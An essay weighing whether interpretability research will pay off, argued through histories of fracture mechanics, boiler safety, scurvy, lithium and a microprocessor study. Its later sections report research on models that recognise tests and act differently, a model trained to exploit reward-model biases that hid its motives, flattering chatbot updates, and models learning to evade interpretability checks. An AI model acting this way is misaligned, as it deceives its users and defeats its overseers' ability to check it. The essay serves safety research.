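Counts of grants and patents show how often research pays off, but they don't show how it pays off. The general-science argument also draws on the histories of individual fields, and the science of fracture looks like one of the best examples. Engineers once had little idea why metal structures broke under loads they should have borne easily. Today airlines fly aircraft that may contain cracks, and engineers can calculate how long those aircraft can fly safely.

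Ships became much safer before their builders had an accepted theory of how steel breaks, and boilers did so with little help from theory. The research that eventually produced the theory of fracture began with a practical problem.

### Griffith's theory of cracks

A. A. Griffith was an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the British government's aeronautical laboratory. C. F. Jenkin, a professor of engineering, asked him to study the scratches that filing and grinding leave on machine parts, which make the parts break sooner under repeated loads. *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (Griffith, 1920) begins with the usual theory, that a part breaks when the stress (force per unit area) at its worst point passes a limit. On that theory the size of a scratch makes no difference, so a scratch a ten-thousandth of an inch deep in a one-inch shaft should do as much harm as a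 groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper. But tests showed that small scratches do less harm than large ones.

Griffith therefore looked at energy instead. Stretched material stores energy, as a spring does. When a crack lengthens, the material around it relaxes and releases some of this energy, but it takes energy to pull the material apart and create new surfaces. The crack spreads if the release is larger than the cost. For a wide, thin plate with a crack of length 2a at right angles to the pull, the change in energy for each unit of the plate's thickness is

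U = 4aγ − πσ²a²/E

Here σ is the stress on the plate, γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of new surface, and E is Young's modulus, a measure of the material's stiffness. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the crack, but the release grows with its square, so beyond a certain length the crack runs on by itself. At that length a tiny extension leaves U unchanged, which means that 4γ − 2πσ²a/E = 0. Rearranging gives the stress at which the plate breaks:

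σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

A crack four times as long therefore halves the stress that a part can bear.

Griffith tested this on glass because it stretches in proportion to the load until it breaks and he could estimate its surface energy. He made cracks in thin glass bulbs and burst them by internal pressure. *The Griffith Paper* (Suo, 2016) gives the results in metric units. A bulb with a 3.8 mm crack broke at 6.0 megapascals (MPa). A 22.6 mm crack is 5.9 times as long, and the square root of 5.9 is about 2.4, so a bulb with that crack should break at 6.0 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5 MPa, which is what Griffith measured.

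The theory was less successful at predicting a bulb's strength from the properties of the glass alone. Griffith reported that the bulbs broke within about 10 per cent of the predicted stress, but he had miscalculated the stored energy, an error acknowledged in a note at the end of the paper. With the correct formula and his own figure for surface energy, the predicted stress for the 3.8 mm crack is about 3.3 MPa, little more than half of what the bulb withstood. The relation between strength and crack length still held after the correction.

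Griffith did foresee that his work could lead to stronger materials. He concluded that ordinary materials are weak because they contain tiny flaws, and that without flaws they might be 10 or 20 times as strong. He drew fresh glass fibres that bore up to 900,000 pounds per square inch, compared with 24,900 for an ordinary glass rod. But he did not solve the problem Jenkin had given him, which concerned metal under repeated loads. His formula describes a brittle material under a steady load. He thought that repeated loads broke metal by changing its density, and that his laboratory's results left "little room for doubt" about this, but the explanation did not last.

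Knott (2015) writes in *Phenomena of rupture and flow in solids* that all later attempts to calculate the fracture strength of real materials derive from Griffith's paper. But for more than twenty years, the paper had little effect on ship design.

### Ships that broke in the cold

On a still night in January 1943, a new tanker, the *Schenectady*, broke in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon. American shipyards had switched from riveting to welding to build ships faster. A crack tends to stop at the edge of a riveted plate, but it can run through a weld into the next plate.

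When an official Board of Investigation reported in 1946, 970 of 4,694 welded merchant ships had suffered fractures, according to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding research organisation TWI. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, which defends the *Schenectady*'s builder, adds that only 25 of the ships broke completely. The Board blamed notches, such as sharp corners and bad welds, in steel that was "notch sensitive", meaning a notch could make it brittle at the temperatures where the ships sailed.

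The tanker *Capitan* broke in two in December 1948. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the break to a crack near the top of the hull. The crack was corroded, so it had been there for some time, and it probably came from a bump against something like a mooring post. It spread on a night of heavy seas, when the air temperature had fallen from 69 to 34 degrees Fahrenheit in twelve hours. The steel met the standards for strength, but when the government bought it, nobody thought notch sensitivity, which is how much a notch or crack weakens a metal, was important.

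Much of the early improvement came from changes in design. Builders rounded the square corners of cargo hatches, where many fractures had started. They also cut slots in hulls and covered them with riveted straps, so that a running crack would stop at the gap. The University of Cambridge's teaching page *Fracture* credits design changes with cutting the fracture rate in Liberty ships, mass-produced wartime cargo ships, from about 30 to 5 per cent. Engineers at the time were generally unaware of fracture theory.

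In a letter issued with Williams and Meyerson's report, the government's Ship Structure Committee called the straps "only a defensive solution" but said that research had found no other remedy for existing ships. The tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* had the four straps that the rules required, but both still broke in two in 1952, according to the Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021).

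Rounding the hatch corners was based on a theory older than Griffith's. In 1913 Charles Inglis, a Cambridge engineer, showed naval architects that the stress at the end of a narrow opening is about 2√(a/ρ) times the stress elsewhere, where a is half the opening's length and ρ is the radius of its tip. Quadrupling the radius halves the extra stress. Griffith used this work in his own calculations. Thirty years after Inglis published it in a journal for shipbuilders, shipyards were still cutting square hatches, and they changed the practice only after a run of ships had broken.

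The improvement in steel owed even less to theory. In a Charpy test, a pendulum breaks a small notched bar and the tester measures how much energy the bar absorbs. Investigators tested plates from damaged ships and found that the results matched whether a crack had started in a plate, run through it or stopped there. By the early 1950s they could treat the temperature at which a steel absorbed 20 joules as a rough limit, above which brittle fractures did not start. In 1957 Lloyd's Register, which sets standards for ships, made minimum Charpy values compulsory, according to TWI. This was a year before Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton reported the first controlled laboratory brittle fracture of unwelded steel plate at stresses well below its normal yield stress.

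The Charpy rule also shows the weakness of relying on a correlation. When steelmakers changed the alloy, grain size or heat treatment, 20 joules no longer marked the safe limit. Leo Gao hopes to avoid this kind of failure by preferring understanding to quick fixes. In this case, though, researchers found the limit through more testing, and regulators set a higher figure (47 joules at 0°C).

### From glass to metal

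Griffith's formula greatly underestimates the strength of steel, because metal stretches and flows at the tip of a crack, which absorbs far more energy than creating the new surfaces. George Irwin, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, studied during the war how projectiles pierce armour, and then turned to fracture in general. In the late 1940s he and the physicist Egon Orowan separately proposed counting all the energy a growing crack absorbs. If Gc is that energy per unit area of crack, the formula becomes σ = √(EGc/πa).

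In 1957 Irwin showed that engineers could describe the stresses near the tip of a crack with a single number, the stress intensity factor K. For Griffith's plate, K = σ√(πa), where σ is the stress and a is half the length of the crack. The crack spreads when K reaches a critical value Kc, the toughness of the material. An engineer can measure Kc on a small sample and use it to predict when a large structure will break. If an aluminium alloy has a toughness of 30 MPa√m and carries a stress of 100 MPa, the critical half-length is (30/100)²/π = 0.029 metres, so the part can survive a crack up to about 57 mm long, or about 14 mm at twice the stress.

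Irwin's work began in a navy laboratory and later helped engineers design aircraft, pipelines and nuclear reactors. But the navy paid for research on fracture because it wanted to know why things break, so the work falls between exploratory and targeted research, like the most widely used science in Project Hindsight.

### The Comet

The Comet was the first jet airliner. In January and April 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, near Elba and Naples, killing 56 people. The investigation went to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, where Griffith had burst his glass bulbs. Engineers put a third Comet in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the change of pressure on each flight. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and after the equivalent of another 1,830 the cabin split, starting at the corner of a window. The cause was fatigue, the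 growth of cracks under repeated loads.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) attributes the Elba crash to the same cause. That aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The Comet lost near Naples had made 900, and searchers recovered too little of it for a firm conclusion about why it crashed.

The manufacturer, de Havilland, had tested its design harder than the rules required. In 1953 it put a section of cabin through about 16,000 pressurisations before a crack appeared at a window corner, and it expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights. But it had earlier pumped the same section up to twice the normal pressure to check its strength. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which lowered the stress there when the pressure returned to normal. The cabins of the passengers'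 aircraft had not been stretched this way, so they were less resistant to fatigue than the test section. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that this might happen, but thought the margin large enough. The inquiry found his judgement reasonable, given what engineers knew at the time.

De Havilland had also calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of metal near the window corners. Measurements on the aircraft in the tank suggested that the stress at the very edge was about 43,000 pounds per square inch, two thirds of the stress that would break the alloy outright. De Havilland did not trust more detailed calculations and preferred to rely on tests. The inquiry did not blame the company, but noted that methods for calculating such stresses already existed and deserved wider use.

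The Comet case suggests that a test can mislead people who do not understand what they are testing. It is poor evidence that fracture theory saved lives, though, because the investigators found the fault with a water tank and strain gauges, without Griffith's formula. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that British rules from 1956 called for repeated-load tests on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. Testing alone would not have suggested this rule, which is based on how an overload affects metal.

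### Rules that assume cracks exist

The Comet had a "safe life", a number of flights after which the airline would repair or replace its parts. Boeing and others preferred "fail-safe" designs, in which other parts take over the load if one breaks. Neither approach was enough. In 1969 a flaw left over from manufacture broke the wing of a nearly new F-111 military jet, and the US Air Force began requiring designers to assume such flaws from the first flight. In 1977 fatigue tore part of the tail from a Boeing 707, a fail-safe design. In 1978 the FAA adopted its own version of the Air Force's approach, called damage tolerance, for new airliners. This requires manufacturers to assume that cracks exist and show that inspectors will find them before they become dangerous. The Comet inquiry had already accepted that no practical standard would keep every crack out of an aircraft's skin.

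To set the time between inspections, engineers need to know how fast a crack grows. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues found that growth depends on how much Irwin's K rises and falls with each load:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here da/dN is the crack's growth in one load cycle, ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K in that cycle, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material. For many metals m is about 3, so doubling the load makes a crack of a given size grow about eight times as fast. Engineers add up this growth to calculate how long a crack takes to go from the smallest size an inspector can reliably find to the critical length. If it takes 20,000 flights, an inspection every 5,000 gives about four chances to find the crack.

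Calculating how cracks grow is the best support for premise 1 in the history of fracture, because trial and error could not easily have replaced it. A manufacturer cannot test every crack that might appear in every part, but it can calculate how each would grow. But the calculation still depends on people finding the cracks. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage because of damage that nobody had detected.

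The support for premise 2 is weaker. The benefit was unforeseen only in the narrow sense that Griffith did not mention inspection schedules. Jenkin had asked him how scratches weaken metal parts under repeated loads, and the FAA's 1978 rules deal with almost the same problem. Griffith could have given a theory of impact if asked: parts break at scratches, and engineers who know how much a scratch weakens a part can keep it from breaking. His answer then took 58 years to reach the FAA's rules.

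### Boilers

Exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, many of them on American steamboats. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, investigated the causes with money from the US Treasury. Some engineers believed that water broke down on hot iron and produced explosive hydrogen. Others thought that spraying water into overheated steam caused a sudden surge of pressure. The Institute's committee found no support for the hydrogen theory, and its tests showed that the spray lowered the pressure. The committee also heated small boilers gradually until they exploded violently, so ordinary excess pressure was enough to explain many disasters.

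The committee's targeted research helped by ruling out mistaken explanations and measuring how heat affects the strength of boiler metal. The committee also proposed regulations, but Congress passed only a weak law in 1838. After many more deaths, Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852, which required inspectors to test steamboat boilers with water under pressure and engineers to hold licences. On land, insurance companies inspected the boilers they covered, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a national code.

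Such codes rest on simple mechanics. In a cylindrical boiler of radius r and wall thickness t, steam at pressure p puts a stress of pr/t on the wall. With a radius of one metre, a 10 mm wall and a pressure of 0.7 MPa, the stress is 70 MPa. If the plate breaks at 350 MPa, the boiler has a safety factor of five. The factor allows for rust, bad rivets, hidden flaws and anything else the engineer does not know. A boiler-maker who uses a large enough factor can do without a theory of cracks, but the boiler will be heavier. Aircraft cannot carry so much extra metal, which helps to explain why fracture theory mattered more to their designers.

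Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, contributed little to boiler safety. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot published his theory of what limits an engine's output only in 1824. Carnot wanted to know how to get more work from heat, and his successors' science led to more efficient engines and, less predictably, to better refrigeration. Engineers did need to know how steam pressure rises with temperature, but they could measure that directly. The search for efficiency also encouraged higher pressures, which made boiler failures more dangerous. Steam engines are therefore a good example of how understanding can improve a technology without making it much safer.

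### How far neural networks resemble steel

Fracture research succeeded partly because the laws researchers found are stable. A given alloy at a given temperature has much the same toughness in a laboratory sample as in a wing. Neural networks have some of this stability. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a trained model exactly and change any part of it, which no metallurgist could do with a ship. But interpretability has no equivalent of K, which researchers can measure on a small sample and use to predict when a large system will fail. Features and circuits explain particular computations, but nobody has shown how to combine them to calculate a safe limit. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently as a result. Tests of the Comet's cabin were misleading too, but only because the testers had physically altered it.

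Engineers could also learn from many visible failures. They had hundreds of cracked ships to compare, and even the *Schenectady* did not sink. Researchers can likewise study as many wrong answers from neural networks as they want, but the failures that worry safety researchers most are harder to notice than a broken ship. If a model successfully deceives its users, nobody will know there is a failure to examine unless they already suspect it. Some of these failures may also be too harmful to learn from through repeated cases.

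Finally, engineers kept using the same materials, so what they learned about an aluminium alloy from one aircraft applied to the next. The Comet became a source of data after its crashes. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, report tests on one of several Comet cabins set aside for research, and drew conclusions that they thought had some general significance. Even with steel, though, the 20-joule rule no longer held when the recipe changed. Developers replace AI models far more often than aircraft builders change alloys, and whether knowledge of one model carries over to its successors is still in dispute.

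## The analogies to biology and to software debugging

Interpretability researchers often compare their field to biology, because a trained neural network, like a living cell, has working parts. They also compare it to debugging ordinary software. Both comparisons mostly concern premise 3, that interpretability yields real understanding of neural networks, but the history of medicine is also a test of premise 1, that understanding brings benefits.

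### The microscope

Goodfire compares building interpretability tools to inventing the microscope. Doctors use microscopes for diagnosis, but the essay gives more weight to the deeper understanding of biology that followed, which led to methods and applications far outside optics. The example supports premises 1 and 2, although the benefits came slowly. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, but most doctors did not accept that bacteria cause disease until about two hundred years later.

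Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, also compare their tools to a microscope. Training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces intricate results. They suggest that features are the basic units of a model's computation, much as cells are the basic units of a body. They warn against taking the comparison with cells too literally, because biologists can define a cell, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

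Lindsey and colleagues also studied their model less directly than a biologist studies a cell under a microscope. They built a second, "replacement" model, in which 30 million features imitate the neurons of the original, and traced the links between those features. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they added correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also used the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves from one word to another, without explaining them. The result is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they had to test it on that model.

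"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method, attribution graphs, gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, the method revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model reached "Austin" partly by way of Texas and partly through a direct shortcut from "Dallas". Features for planned rhymes appeared in about half of the poems examined, and it was unclear whether the model had improvised the rhymes in the rest or the method had missed the plan.

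Whether a quarter is a good result depends on the purpose. It is enough to discover that a model can plan ahead, just as naturalists learned a great deal from the few things early lenses showed clearly. But someone checking a model for deception cannot choose which prompts matter. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. If deceptive computations tend to fall in the other three quarters, researchers will not learn this from their successes.

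### Biology and physics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose that interpretability serve as the biology of deep learning and that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, serve as its physics. They add a third level, psychology, which studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Learning mechanics treats training rather like the motion of an object under forces. It is meant to predict overall quantities, such as a network's error, and explains little about what a particular neuron means.

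One success of neural network theory resembles the way engineers use fracture toughness. Training works best at a certain step size η, and in an ordinary network that value falls as the layers get wider, so developers would have to search for it again at every size. Theorists write the step size as η = η₀ × (width)^c and work out the exponent c. If c is −1, a network four times as wide needs a quarter of the step size. The best η₀ then stays nearly constant as width changes, so developers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. But knowing the best step size only helps people train a model efficiently, and doesn't help them predict whether it will deceive anyone.

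Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement. They find this natural because meanings are hard to express mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it. They also list assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave unstated, such as that each circuit is located in particular components of the network, and that complicated computations consist of simpler modules. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. It would then explain why a network has the parts it does, as evolution does for organisms in biology.

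Biology has few laws as exact as those of physics but has brought enormous benefits, so a qualitative science can still support premise 1. The proposal is less helpful to Richard Ngo's case that interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. If Simon and colleagues are right, much of that understanding will come from learning mechanics, and the general-science argument would support funding it at least as strongly as funding interpretability.

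### A cure that stopped working

Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors. The blog Idle Words (2010) describes how the British navy cured it and then lost the cure. In 1799 the navy ordered lemon juice for all its ships on foreign service. Its hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 but only two between 1806 and 1810. But people had little understanding of why citrus fruit worked, as Armston-Sheret (2024) points out in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*.

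In 1860 the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British plantations in the West Indies. Fresh lime juice has about a quarter of the power of lemon juice against scurvy, but many people believed that lemons worked because they were acidic, and limes are more acidic. The navy's juice was weaker still because it had stood in open tanks and run through copper pipes, and both air and copper destroy vitamin C. For years nobody noticed, because steamships had made voyages so short that few sailors went without fresh food for long enough to fall ill. In 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole. Within five weeks half of his sledging party had scurvy, and so did some of the men who had stayed on the ship and never missed a dose of juice.

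By then, thanks in large part to the microscope, doctors had a powerful new theory that bacteria cause disease. Some decided that scurvy was poisoning by "ptomaines", which bacteria supposedly produced in badly preserved meat. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an unsigned article in a medical journal, describes an experiment that seemed to confirm this. One group of monkeys ate meat from freshly opened tins and stayed free of scurvy. A second group ate meat from tins that had stood open for some days and developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the same stale meat with an apple or a banana every day and developed a milder form. The article raises the question of whether lime juice was "a mere fetich", and describes the experiments as strong support, as far as they went, for the ptomaine theory.

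The organisers of Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition therefore left salt meat behind, and Scott's medical staff inspected every tin as the cook opened it. Scurvy broke out anyway. Fresh seal meat and home-grown watercress cured it because both contain vitamin C, but the ptomaine theory also predicted that fresh meat would work.

Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were studying another disease, beriberi, in pigeons when they decided to try a mammal. They happened to choose guinea pigs, which, like people and unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C. The guinea pigs developed scurvy on a diet of grain, so researchers finally had an animal on which to test explanations of the disease. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, dates general acceptance of the vitamin explanation to about 1920.

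Scurvy is good evidence for premise 1. Anyone who had known about vitamin C would have worried about the copper pipes and ignored the acidity. The case also supports premise 2, although the unforeseen benefit came from research on a named disease, as it often did among the medical grants. But it also shows that a wrong explanation can be worse than none. If the navy had kept buying the same lemons without any theory, its sailors would have stayed healthy. The belief that acidity prevented scurvy made it seem safe to switch from those lemons. A developer with a plausible but mistaken account of why a safety method works could similarly change the part that makes it work.

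### Drugs that nobody can explain

Medicine also has many treatments that work without anyone knowing how. John Cade, a psychiatrist in Melbourne, discovered lithium's calming effect by accident in the late 1940s during experiments on rodents, as Pickard (2017) recounts in *Genomics of Lithium Action and Response*. Lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Its mechanism remains unknown after seven decades of intensive research, according to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*. American regulators can approve a drug without a known mechanism if it is safe and has some effect. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the diabetes drug metformin as an example.

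Because researchers don't know how lithium works, doctors have no laboratory test to predict which patients it will help, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version. When researchers do know a drug's mechanism, they can look for likely side effects in advance and sometimes shorten the trials. Still, lithium has helped patients for generations without this knowledge.

A trial can substitute for understanding as long as people keep using what the researchers tested. Lithium stays the same from year to year, but the navy changed its juice, and nobody tested the new juice until sailors fell ill. AI developers change their models constantly, so their position is closer to the navy's, but they can test each new version. A proper test of the lime juice would have exposed the problem without any knowledge of vitamins.

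How well a test result predicts a network's performance on other problems depends on what the network has learned. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to report the gravitational forces, its answers were nonsense, with a different law of gravitation for each part of the data. Newton's law barely improved on the old predictions of where planets would appear, but it also covered tides and falling apples. A network that has learned only a patchwork of rules could pass any number of tests that resemble its training and still fail on a problem Newton's law would solve easily.

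### The microprocessor

Unlike Scott's doctors, who had very little data, interpretability researchers have as much as they want. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether complete data would be enough to understand a system. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Their test is relevant to neural networks because neuroscience inspired the search for circuits in them, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes.

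Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Good methods should lead towards a description like this. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and built a simulation that reproduced all 3,510 of its main transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

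Neuroscientists often infer what part of a brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated this by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 200 that two games needed, and 186 that only one game needed. Each of those 186 does some simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, that the game happened to need as it started up, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

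They then looked for transistors that responded to something on the screen, as neuroscientists look for brain cells that respond to a particular sight. A few switched on and off at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed dot. Jonas and Kording showed five of these, but knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were a by-product of the computation. They also used a method that infers that one region influences another if the first region's past activity helps to predict the second's future activity. It found some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, the register that holds results, on the other registers. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six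 patterns. Some of these did match the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, but this explained little about how the chip computes.

All of these analyses produced orderly results that would have looked respectable in a paper about brains. Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, so they concluded that the approach was at fault. They thought they would have done better if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or had known that chips contain adders and looked for one. *A dynamical perspective* applies the same lesson to biologists' large datasets on gene activity in single cells.

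The study does not settle the matter for interpretability. It observed the chip only while three games started up, which uses only part of the chip, and interpretability researchers have a more demanding test than disabling a transistor. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside a language model, they expected the answer to change to "Sacramento", and it did. The equivalent on the chip would be to overwrite a 2 with a 3 in a register and correctly predict the new sum, and someone who can do that reliably has learned what the register holds.

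However, researchers can find misleading patterns in neural networks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and several other methods, including some that test for cause and effect, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Random networks can serve as a control, because if a method explains a random network as convincingly as a trained one, its explanation isn't evidence of what the trained network learned.

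### Debugging

In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger. To find a fault, a programmer can add print statements, each of which displays a value while the program runs. Each reveals a little, and the programmer has to guess which values to display. A debugger pauses the program and shows the values of all its variables. Gao thinks people who study only a model's outward behaviour are like a programmer who has only print statements.

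Suppose that a program should find the lowest of three prices, 9, 10 and 25, but gives the answer 10. Its main lines are these:

```
cheapest = prices[0]
for price in prices:
    if price < cheapest:
        cheapest = price
```

The program starts with the first price as the cheapest, then goes through the list and switches to any lower price it finds. The programmer prints the prices and sees 9, 10 and 25, which is right. Printing the cheapest price so far after each step gives 9, 10, 10, so the program seems to treat 10 as less than 9. The programmer suspects that the "<" is the wrong way round and changes it to ">". The program then correctly returns 9, but when given the prices 12 and 15, it returns 15 instead of 12.

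With a debugger, the programmer pauses the program at the comparison and sees the values '9' and '10'. The quotation marks mean that the program has read the prices as text. Computers compare text one character at a time, as in a dictionary, so '10' comes before '9' because '1' comes before '9'. The programmer couldn't see this from the print statements, because the text 9 and the number 9 look the same on the screen. The programmer changes the sign back and adds one line to convert the text to numbers. This works for every list of prices, and the programmer knows why. Swapping the sign was the sort of repair Gao warns about, in which people toggle settings until the software happens to work again.

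Goodfire wants similar tools for AI models, citing an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off, and Goodfire argues that better tools might have let them trace the feeling to a cause. Potts uses the same case to make the opposite point. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found the causes by informal analysis and fixed the fault by changing the training and the chatbot's standing instructions, without using interpretability. These methods, the equivalent of print statements, were enough to fix the fault, but only after the update had reached the public.

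The pricing bug was easy to solve with the debugger because a person had written the program and named its variables. A programmer who sees the value of "cheapest" already knows what the variable is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Their variables have no such names, so researchers have to label each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it, and they may choose the wrong label.

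The programmer also had a specification, a statement of what the program should do, so it was clear that the right answer was 9. Nobody can write down the right response to everything a person might ask a chatbot, so it can be unclear whether a given response is a fault. For example, a slightly flattering response may just be polite.

Ordinary programs also have separable parts. Everyone can agree where the code that reads prices from a file ends and the code that compares them begins. But sparse autoencoders do not produce a unique breakdown of a network's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, so researchers cannot say that one set of features is the true list of parts. If Nick Cammarata is right that most single neurons are understandable after all, this difficulty may be smaller than it looks.

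Finally, the repair stayed where the programmer put it, whereas the effects of training can spread. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores responses during training. Those researchers had given the model text saying that reward models favor chocolate in recipes and poems that end with a verse about the poem. They then trained it to add the chocolate but not the verse, and it began to do both. When someone asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate", mainly because of a strong habit specific to recipes and partly because of a general tendency to write what reward models favor. Suppressing the general tendency was enough to change the answer to "vegetables", but it left the stronger habit in place.

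A commenter on Gao's essay objects that debugging requires far less than the full understanding Gao hopes for, because a programmer can stop once the bug is fixed. A researcher who wants to be certain about even one question must show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network overturns the answer, and a large network contains too much detail for that. The commenter once hoped that looser arguments would be enough, but has become less optimistic, partly because of self-repair, in which other components make up for one that researchers have disabled.

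Some of these gaps may narrow. Programmers manage to debug old software after its developers have left and its documentation has been lost. Gao and colleagues train networks with very few connections, which makes the parts easier to separate. They can explain some behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a 2022 study of a roughly similar behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. But they built these new networks to be easy to understand. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding.

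### What complete access can and cannot do

Researchers have more access to a neural network than anyone has to a living thing. Simon and colleagues note that researchers can record every weight and activation and know the equations that govern training. The only difficulty is that the system is so complex. Potts thinks such a system should be much easier to understand than an organism, and observes that biologists are undaunted by their task. Doctors had no animal in which to study scurvy until the early twentieth century, but an interpretability researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times in an afternoon, changing a different feature each time.

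Complete access to a network's internals is the best reason to expect interpretability to progress faster than biology did. It doesn't guarantee this, because Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip and their analysis still didn't explain how it worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of a body, and say that understanding is still elusive. Complete access lets researchers test an explanation quickly, but they have to think of it first, so access helps most where they already have good ideas about what to look for.

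The analogies are weakest where a model can recognise a test and behave differently. Cells do not change their behaviour because a biologist is watching, and lithium has the same effect in a trial as at home. Ordinary software can recognise a test only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests for its diesel cars, but a language model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Complete access to the model does not solve this, because repeating an experiment exactly also repeats whatever gave the test away. Even a perfect record of a model's activity during a test may be a poor guide to its activity with a real user. Psychologists know this problem well, since participants often guess what an experiment is about.

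The same difficulty makes models' behaviour less trustworthy as evidence, which is a reason to look inside them. Developers have already used steering to make a model less aware of being tested. In another example, the chocolate-loving model kept its motives secret when people asked, because its training had also penalised it for mentioning the reward model's biases. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing those biases that was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried. When they presented the same 100 messages without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of an extra verse in one poem fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. But they knew which secret to look for, because other researchers had planted it, and the text they used to train their tool included documents that described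 it.

A developer could also make such a feature useless by training against it. Another commenter on Gao's essay warns that using interpretability to correct models creates an incentive for obfuscation. If developers keep retraining a model until the warning feature stops activating, the model may still do the same thing without activating it. Biology does supply a close parallel here, because bacteria become resistant to antibiotics that doctors use too often. Doctors keep some antibiotics in reserve for this reason, and developers could likewise keep some interpretability tools out of training and use them only to check the finished model.

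## Whether the understanding arrives in time and applies to later AI systems

A developer can reserve an interpretability tool for checking finished models only if the tool exists before the models do and works on them. Premise 4 assumes that the understanding will arrive in time and will apply to the AI systems that matter.

Judging by the histories of other fields, the understanding may arrive too late. In Project Hindsight, some undirected science took 20 years or more to reach a weapon system. The research behind newborn care had a lag of about 17 years, and Griffith's work on cracks took 58 years to reach American aviation rules. Current forecasts for advanced AI leave much less time.

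### The race

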